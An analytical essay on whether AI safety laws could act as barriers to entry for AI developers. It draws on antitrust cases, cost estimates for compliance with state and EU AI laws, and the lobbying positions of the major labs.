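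Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists helps explain why voters put up with such rules, which Stigler says less about. The Baptists give voters a moral reason to support the law. Yandle came to the theory through reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to make the rules cheaper, but he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. He concluded that firms benefit most from regulation when it addresses a widespread public concern.

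According to Yandle, officials go along because they prefer simple rules that apply to everybody. Such rules leave less room for mistakes, are easier to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness". A flat requirement on every AI developer would appeal to officials for these reasons, and small firms find flat costs the hardest to bear. Yandle's theory, which he calls crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, predicts which rules will pass, but not whether they do any good.

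### When the strategy fails

Krattenmaker and Salop propose that a court first ask whether the conduct significantly raised competitors' costs, and then whether this gave the firm the power to raise its own price. The second question matters because a firm can ruin several competitors and gain nothing if those that remain keep the price down. Krattenmaker and Salop devised the test for contracts that cut competitors off from suppliers, but the same questions apply to a rule. Liebeler, in *Exclusion and Efficiency*, objected that they left too little room for a firm to defend conduct that also had benefits. It would be a similar mistake to apply the test to a safety rule without counting the harm the rule prevents.

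Many AI safety rules would probably fail the second step. A $10 million testing requirement might close small start-ups, but those start-ups do not hold down the price of frontier models. To profit, a frontier lab would need a rule that seriously hurts its well-funded competitors, such as one that requires a licence they cannot get or a long delay before they can release a model.

The strategy also fails if the rule binds only the largest firms. When the leader in the two-firm example pays 3 more per unit and the rival pays nothing, the leader's profit falls from 711 to 608 and the rival's rises to 765. The rival then has a commercial reason to campaign for the rule. Legislators often favour small firms. Under the oil import limits that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Several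 AI laws exempt developers below a threshold of training compute or revenue, but one large lab may still profit at the expense of others above the threshold.

Rivals that the rule doesn't cover can take most of the gain. Suppose the example has a third firm, also with a unit cost of 20, so that each firm earns 400 before the rule. The rule again adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and 12 to one rival's, but doesn't apply to the third firm. The leader's profit rises only to about 431, while the third firm's rises to about 564. With two such outsiders the leader's profit doesn't change, and with three it falls. In AI, the outsiders could be foreign developers and open-weight models. A lab that wanted a safety law for profit would therefore care a great deal about whether the law applied to them.

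Competitors subject to the rule can adapt too. If the rival found a cheaper way to comply and cut its extra cost from 12 to 5, the leader would earn about 693, less than it did without the rule. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that their model leaves out such responses, though they think rivals have limited scope for them.

Each firm that would benefit from a rule would rather let another firm pay for the lobbying. Suppose two leading firms each stand to gain 111 from a rule and the campaign for it would cost 150. Neither will pay for it alone, even though together they would come out ahead. Stigler suggests that concentrated industries can put more resources into such campaigns. In language-model services, where four firms hold most of the market, free riding should be less of a problem than in an industry with hundreds of sellers.

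Free-riding also weakens the opposition. Krattenmaker and Salop give an example in which excluding competitors earns a firm 100 but costs the competitors 50 and consumers 75. The competitors would pay up to 50 to prevent it, but the firm would pay up to 100 to secure it. Competitors and consumers together could spend up to 125 and win, but each consumer loses too little to bother and hopes that somebody else will act.

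A firm that wins a favourable rule may also lose control of it. Suppose the regulator later raises the leader's extra cost from 3 to 7 and leaves the rival's at 12. The leader then earns 676, less than the 711 it made before anyone regulated the market. Salop and Scheffman note that a firm often cannot undo an increase in its rivals' costs, and they count this as an advantage because competitors then know that the higher costs will last. But the firm is also stuck with the rule. Yandle gives the example of AT&T, whose telephone monopoly rested on regulation. The company's inventions helped create new businesses that came to offer better prospects than telephones, but the rules kept it out of them.

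## Has safety been a pretext for restraining competition before?

Companies have often cited safety, sometimes sincerely, as a reason for restraining competitors. The best-documented case involved the tubing that carries electrical wires through the walls and floors of buildings.

### The steel companies' vote against plastic

In 1980 almost all of this tubing, called conduit, was steel. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, had begun to sell a plastic version that it said was easier to bend and cheaper to install. To reach most customers, Carlon needed approval in the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules that the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises every three years. Many state and local governments copied the code into law. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories relied on it too, so a product that it left out was hard to sell even where no law required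 approval.

A panel of experts considered each proposal first, and no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. The panel rejected plastic conduit at first but approved it in December 1979, after Carlon had supplied more tests. But a simple majority of the members present at the Association's annual meeting could overturn the panel's decision, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

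According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies agreed to pack the meeting, recruiting 230 new members and spending more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director and employees of divisions that sold no electrical products. Few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. Their leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) adds that Allied used a seating chart and kept its voters in the room until two in the morning, when the members approved the whole code.

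Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Carlon had planned to bring only four people of its own. By the time it discovered in mid-April that members could send the proposal back from the floor, it was too late to enrol anyone else. The Association's board turned down Carlon's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

Both sides accepted that there was a scientific basis for concern about toxic fumes if plastic conduit burned in a high-rise fire. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe, but also that it had subverted the Association's procedure and had less restrictive ways to oppose plastic conduit. The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples. The Association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings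 in 1987. Starting with low buildings fits the worry about high-rise fires, so the steel companies may have been partly right about the danger.

### Why the lobbying defence failed

Allied argued that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected it, because persuading the Association was the most effective way to influence the governments that adopted its code. The trial judge agreed and threw out the verdict. The appeals court restored it, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision 7–2.

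The majority reasoned that no government had given the Association any official authority, and that many of its members stood to gain from excluding a competitor. Voters can remove legislators who serve an industry badly, but they cannot remove the members of a private committee. Allied's own recruits also made the decision, so Allied did more than try to persuade an independent decision-maker. The justices pointed out that if a genuine wish to influence government were always a defence, competitors could fix a price and claim immunity because they hoped a regulator would adopt it.

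Justice White, dissenting, thought that the earlier rulings should protect people who help write safety codes for governments to enact. The majority replied that companies could still lobby governments directly and argue from accurate evidence before a nonpartisan standards body. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had similarly told the appeals court, in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, that giving such a body accurate information about the hazards of a competitor's product would generally be lawful.

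The jury compensated Carlon only for what it lost because customers shunned an unapproved product. It awarded nothing for the harm from governments adopting the code, though Allied itself said that this adoption caused most of the anticompetitive effect. Labs that vote on a joint AI standard would therefore risk damages for the standard's direct effect on the market, but they might pay nothing for the larger effect if governments wrote the standard into law.

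### The engineers' claim that competition is unsafe

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by saying that price competition itself was dangerous. This was a broader claim than that of the steel companies, which had said that one product was dangerous. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The client could then negotiate, and go to another engineer if the talks failed, but could not compare prices before choosing.

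The Court held that a defendant under the rule of reason may not argue that competition is itself unreasonable, because Congress had already settled that question. It did not examine whether low bids led to worse buildings. It also noted that the society's ban on competitive bidding covered simple and complicated projects alike, and it left the society free to ask for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

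The labs' complaint that racing makes them careless resembles the engineers' argument. A lab's claim that a particular model gives dangerous help to weapon-makers is more like the steel companies' argument, and experts can test that claim. American courts will also consider evidence about a product's hazards.

### The American smog case

The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, according to Time's *Autos*. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation since 1953 to delay the devices. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents for it from others.

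In 1955 the companies had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but it also keeps any company from gaining a lead by inventing one. Few drivers would have paid extra for a device that mostly benefited other people, so a carmaker's main reason to develop one quickly was fear that a competitor would show regulators what was possible. An agreement to move together would remove that fear.

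Such an agreement is vulnerable to outsiders, as events in California show. In 1964 the carmakers told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, so the law would require controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

After eight months of negotiation, the companies settled without paying a fine or admitting guilt, and the court entered its judgment in October 1969. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) recounts. Because there was no trial, the government never had to prove that the companies had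 delayed anything. Private plaintiffs who sued later conceded in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay. The smog case is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than the conduit case.

### The German emissions cartel

The second car case ended with the carmakers admitting their involvement. Modern diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Cleaner exhaust generally requires more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular meetings. Between June 2009 and October 2014, they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of average AdBlue consumption.

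From these figures, each company could tell roughly how thoroughly the others meant to clean their exhaust. For example, if a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use no more than a litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres. Each company could therefore be more confident that the others would not try to sell much cleaner cars. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the companies had colluded to avoid competing on cleaning better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to its announcement, reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

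This was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based only on restricting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. It did not determine whether the companies' cars had cleaned exhaust better than the law required, and it did not need to. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that EU law prohibits this type of agreement whether or not anyone carries it out. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock, writing for BMW, maintained that the talks had no influence on the company's products and were meant to help create a network of AdBlue pumps. BMW's tanks were well above the agreed sizes, and the Commission had dropped its more serious allegations, including one about software to restrict AdBlue dosing. BMW nevertheless accepted the fine. The case establishes that the companies made an unlawful agreement, but not how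 much it increased air pollution.

The Commission's competition staff also told the companies in a letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), that eight parts of their cooperation raised no concern. The carmakers could standardise the opening for refilling the tank, because any bottle or pump would then fit and the car would clean its exhaust just as well. They could write common specifications for parts, because these set minimum quality and each company could still demand more. They could share data on expected demand to plan the supply of AdBlue, if the data was anonymous and combined. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions laws, which the American settlement had restricted, provided they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

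Critics of AI pacing fear that labs will hold back more capable products in the name of safety, whereas the authorities in both car cases accused companies of holding back the protective technology itself. A closer AI equivalent would be an agreement among labs not to test their models more thoroughly than a common standard requires. The car cases also weaken the labs' claim that competition makes them less careful, because the authorities in both cases expected competition to produce cleaner cars. Whether it would also produce safer AI depends on whether customers and regulators reward labs for doing more than they must. The German case is still relevant to pacing, even though the carmakers held back a different kind of technology, because a joint slowdown also limits technical development.

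### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Unlike these companies, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, got its way by asking for a law. It sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when it supported a bill to put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. Leading anti-smoking groups also supported the bill. Philip Morris's main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and opponents nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". President Obama signed it in June 2009.

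The law restricted advertising and promotion, which smaller brands need more than famous ones. It also required FDA authorisation for any product that had not been on sale in February 2007, while older products could stay on the market. This gave established brands some protection from new ones. But the law also charged each company fees roughly in proportion to its market share, so Philip Morris paid the most.

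If the law was meant to let Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, take over the market, it did not work. The company's share stayed at around half for the next decade and later slipped. The number of large competitors fell when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, but the law did not require that merger. Market share is an imperfect test, though, because Philip Morris might have lost customers sooner without the law, and a firm can profit from higher prices without gaining share.

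The strongest new competition came from electronic cigarettes, which the FDA did not bring under the law until 2016. By 2018 a young company, Juul, sold most of the e-cigarettes bought in ordinary American shops. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul that December and later wrote off nearly all of the investment. Once the FDA began to review e-cigarettes, it rejected applications covering more than a million flavoured products, many from small firms. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in 2021, was a Reynolds product.

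The barrier to entry is therefore easier to see in e-cigarettes than in the cigarettes Philip Morris was selling when it backed the law. The barrier may also have protected people, since many teenagers had taken up flavoured e-cigarettes. Philip Morris had other reasons to support the law, such as wanting more predictable regulation, and we can't infer from its market share how much each reason mattered.

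### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators have cooperated closely on safety for more than forty years without an obvious loss of competition. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators spend about two weeks at a plant looking for weaknesses. The Institute then grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It also costs the operator money, because the plants' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

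The plants became more reliable. In 1980 American reactors produced a little over half of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, but by the early 2000s they produced about 90 percent. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. The Institute was only partly responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own supervision after the accident, and companies that specialised in running reactors later bought some of the plants. But the cooperation did not restrict output as a cartel would, since the reactors produced far more.

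The operators had unusually little to gain from collusion. In the Institute's early years, most were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so they hardly competed for customers. An accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so each wanted the others to run their plants well and lost little by helping. The Institute's reviewers looked at how operators ran their reactors, but did not decide who could build one or how much electricity each operator sold.

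AI labs also share the risk that one company's accident will discredit the whole industry, but they compete hard for the same customers. A lab inspecting a rival's safeguards could learn what product the rival plans to release next. The Institute shows that nominal competitors can police each other's safety and improve their output, but it is weaker evidence that close competitors could do so without also learning how to limit competition among themselves.

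### Why famous cases cannot give a base rate

Famous lawsuits cannot show what fraction of safety cooperation has harmed competition. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted in their brief that the electrical standard was one of 32,000 that more than 420 private organisations had issued. A handful of well-known cases is compatible with companies having abused one standard in a thousand, which would be 32 abuses, or one in ten, which would be 3,200.

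Court cases are a poor guide to how common abuse is. Allied's recruiting left records of fees and seating charts, and Carlon was large enough to pay for years of litigation. A start-up that closes before it has sold anything may never sue. The German cartel was discovered because Daimler confessed to avoid a fine, and a cartel whose members all stay silent may never appear in the records. Successful lobbying leads to even fewer cases, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects it. A search of court records would therefore miss many of the laws that critics of the AI labs worry about most.

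The records also leave out cooperation that went well. Nobody sues over a standard that makes plugs fit sockets, and few people write about it. So the missing cases include both undetected abuses and harmless agreements, and we don't know which are more common. A better estimate would need a random sample of standards and safety laws, including those nobody challenged. For each one, researchers would have to check how strong the evidence of danger was when it was adopted, and which companies gained or lost sales afterwards.

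## Who bears the cost of AI safety laws?

The main AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured which companies they helped or hurt. But the laws specify who must comply and what they must do, and earlier regulations show how such duties affect firms of different sizes. Each law covers developers above a certain threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or revenue.

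### The state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

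A frontier developer with less revenue has much less to do. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds and many of the same duties. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must also share the regulator's operating costs.

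Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, again with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, American Legal Blogger reports. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and will probably cost more than any of the paperwork.

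Few companies exceed both thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that the Illinois law covers, and Google, Meta and xAI very likely qualify too. These companies could hardly avoid the laws by leaving the three states, which lawmakers estimate make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026).

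Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing is exempt from the heavier duties. California also counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so the same start-up would count as a large developer if Amazon bought it.

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act can cover smaller developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", regardless of its developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For developers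 with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of revenue for smaller developers.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European compute threshold. Some belonged to companies much smaller than the leading American labs, such as France's Mistral. But DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that competed with the best American ones, was probably below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or short piece of text. DeepSeek used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. An efficient competitor can therefore fall below a compute threshold, although the European Commission can still designate such a model if it judges the model as capable as those above it.

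### The three federal proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

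The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs and require models to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release, but not every release would have to wait for a licence. The revised FRONTIER Act, the mildest of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards.

It is harder to tell which developers the bills would cover. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had requirements that grew with the size of the developer. One sponsor said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A June draft had set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue, ArcaMax reports. The SAFE AI Act announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety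 Legislation* (2026), promises rules for frontier models but gives no threshold.

| Rule | Coverage threshold | Approval before release? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No | None required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | No | None required |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | No | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
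| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | No | Commission may evaluate models |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Varied with developer size in the July version | No, but government could block a model | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Yes | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Frontier models | No, but government could block a model | Government evaluators inside labs |

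### What compliance costs

The leading labs already do much of what the state laws require. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation focused on such frameworks. Compliance therefore costs these labs little extra, while a company that crosses the threshold for the first time may have to hire a team and write a safety framework from scratch.

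The best-known official cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, but they concern "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a firm with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it.

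The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to calculate that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that critics had applied a worst case too widely, because most AI systems would not count as high-risk and many firms already met some of the requirements.

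Testing a frontier model for help with biological weapons takes rare specialists and a lot of computing, so it could cost far more than these estimates. Suppose all the duties in a law cost $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. For Anthropic, whose revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, it would be less than 0.01 percent. Without the threshold, a company with $10 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on compliance.

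Even for the smallest covered models, a $5 million compliance bill is small next to the cost of building the model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, before salaries, experiments or failed runs. A firm that can pay for this is unlikely to close because of the compliance bill, although the bill still gives its larger competitors a slight advantage.

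Waiting for approval could cost much more than paperwork. Suppose a regulator takes three months to approve each model. An established lab can keep selling its previous model, but a newcomer with no other product earns nothing. If the newcomer spends $20 million a month, the wait costs it $60 million, twelve times the assumed cost of compliance. The length of the wait would depend largely on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few frontier labs, government assessors could work faster than a new industry of private assessors.

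The burden on each developer will also depend on how New York divides its regulator's costs. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five large developers share the bill. If each pays $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue pays 0.4 percent of it, while one with $10 billion pays 0.02 percent. If the state divides the bill in proportion to revenue, both pay the same percentage.

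### How costs vary with a firm's size

The Illinois audit has a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and larger ones to have an auditor check that assessment. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared 2004 payments to auditors by companies that had carried out these requirements. Companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. The smaller companies' median was almost nine times as high, though some of that gap would have existed without the Act.

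Regulation as a whole can cost mid-sized firms a larger share of their wage bill than it costs the smallest firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used records of the jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each wage bill spent on complying with government rules. The share averaged 1.34 percent, rising with size up to about 500 employees and then falling. Exemptions for small firms probably explain some of the rise, and large firms can spread fixed costs over more workers.

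The American AI laws may produce a similar pattern. Developers below the thresholds pay little or nothing, and the largest developers pay little relative to their revenue. Mid-sized competitors just above the $500 million threshold pay the most relative to revenue.

### What European privacy law did to small firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen without a high threshold. It covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with only minor concessions for small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

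Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer attempts also mean fewer successes. The researchers modeled how developers enter the market and how people choose apps, and estimated that the law would reduce users' benefits from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate doesn't account for the value of better privacy. Because almost every app on the store could reach Europeans, the researchers lacked a large unaffected group for comparison, and other changes on the store may explain part of the fall in apps.

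In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising and measuring traffic. The researchers repeatedly recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for visitors from the EU. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the increase in concentration persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

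Profits followed a similar pattern. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies around the world by how much they depended on European customers. The GDPR reduced exposed companies' profits by about 8 percent on average. Profits fell by nearly twice that percentage at small technology firms, while the researchers found no significant effect on the largest ones.

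These studies are good evidence that a broad rule can hurt small companies even when legislators don't intend it to. They are much weaker evidence about SB 53, because it applies to almost no small companies.

### Can thresholds protect small firms?

Legislators can lower a threshold, and SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may later become dangerous and need further legislation. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Duties can also grow while the thresholds stay the same. New York's regulator can add reporting duties without a new vote. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs by November 2026.

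So far, however, New York has moved its threshold the other way. Its original act defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment uses the $500 million revenue test instead, which covers fewer developers. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Small companies got similar relief under Sarbanes-Oxley. Regulators repeatedly postponed the required outside check of their financial controls, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from it.

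A fixed compute threshold can also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, the 10²⁶ operations that cost $140 million will cost $70 million. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to developers at the frontier. Updates could exempt companies that have fallen behind, but only if the legislature adopts them.

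Thresholds may also discourage companies from growing. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and unusually many firms stop just short of that number. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Some American companies similarly tried to stay below Sarbanes-Oxley's $75 million threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that these companies invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders.

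A frontier developer has less reason to stay small. Crossing the $500 million revenue threshold would cost it $5 million a year. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar it earns, another $25 million in revenue would cover that. Only a company that expected to stop growing between $500 million and $525 million would gain by staying below the threshold. A company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 would pass through that range in a few weeks. An approval requirement would be a stronger deterrent, especially if it applied above a compute threshold that a developer could stay under by training a slightly smaller model.

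The duties may still reach small firms through their customers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* says the law may affect businesses it does not cover when companies vet their suppliers. A bank that gets a safety framework and an audit report from OpenAI might ask a start-up for the same documents, and an insurer might make them a condition of cover. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found something similar under the GDPR. Even sites the law did not bind cut back on outside suppliers, and Google lost less business than its competitors did.

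The laws themselves place less of a burden on small firms that adapt someone else's model. In New York, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), but it covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a modification that large would cost more than $45 million at the chip prices above.

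## Do the labs' lobbying positions show that they want barriers to entry?

The labs' lobbying positions mostly do not show that they want barriers to entry. On most of the AI laws debated since 2022, the leading labs asked for weaker or fewer rules, which would be an unlikely way to keep competitors out. But OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic in 2023 and 2026, asked for government licensing or testing of powerful models before release. Critics who say the labs want a moat are usually referring to requests like these.

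### Four explanations and what they predict

A lab that wants barriers to entry is likely to ask for rules that are expensive to meet and hard to repeal, such as licences. It might also oppose exemptions for small firms, but a shrewder lab would accept them, because start-ups do not hold down the price of frontier models. It would instead make sure that the rules covered its well-funded competitors.

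A lab that sincerely wants safety should support rules that cost it money and let the government block its releases, and it should keep supporting them once they look likely to pass. Such a lab might still oppose a badly written bill, so opposition to a single bill is weak evidence of insincerity.

Some labs may want weak rules, and would oppose binding duties and offer voluntary commitments instead. Others may accept some regulation but want preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. A lab that wants preemption can sound sincere, because it endorses regulation and may even praise the state laws it hopes to replace. To tell it apart from a sincere supporter of regulation, one has to ask whether it would let states go further than Congress.

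A company can want different things on different issues, and its executives can disagree, so the explanations may all be partly true.

### OpenAI

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the measure most consistent with wanting barriers to entry. But six days later, OpenAI argued in a published note that companies and open-source projects should be allowed to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

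In Europe, OpenAI asked for less regulation. In a 2022 white paper later obtained by *Time*, it told EU officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. Under that view, they would have avoided the AI Act's heaviest duties. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he took this back within days.

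OpenAI then gave up on licensing. In August 2024 it wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his bill on catastrophic AI risks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of the state and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This reversal is hard to explain if OpenAI wanted licensing as a barrier to entry, since by then it had more money for compliance and more competitors to shut out. A critic could reply that DeepSeek had just shown that some of the most threatening competitors were in China, where an American licensing agency would have no power.

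Since 2025 OpenAI has mostly asked for one federal rule. That March it proposed that the federal government shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In August, while California was debating SB 53, it asked Governor Newsom to treat any lab that had signed a federal safety agreement or the EU's code of practice as complying with state requirements. It spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act in December, but again called for a federal law.

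OpenAI's fullest proposal is a June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology has examined provision by provision. Under the blueprint, Congress would copy the common requirements of SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and stop states from regulating the same risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

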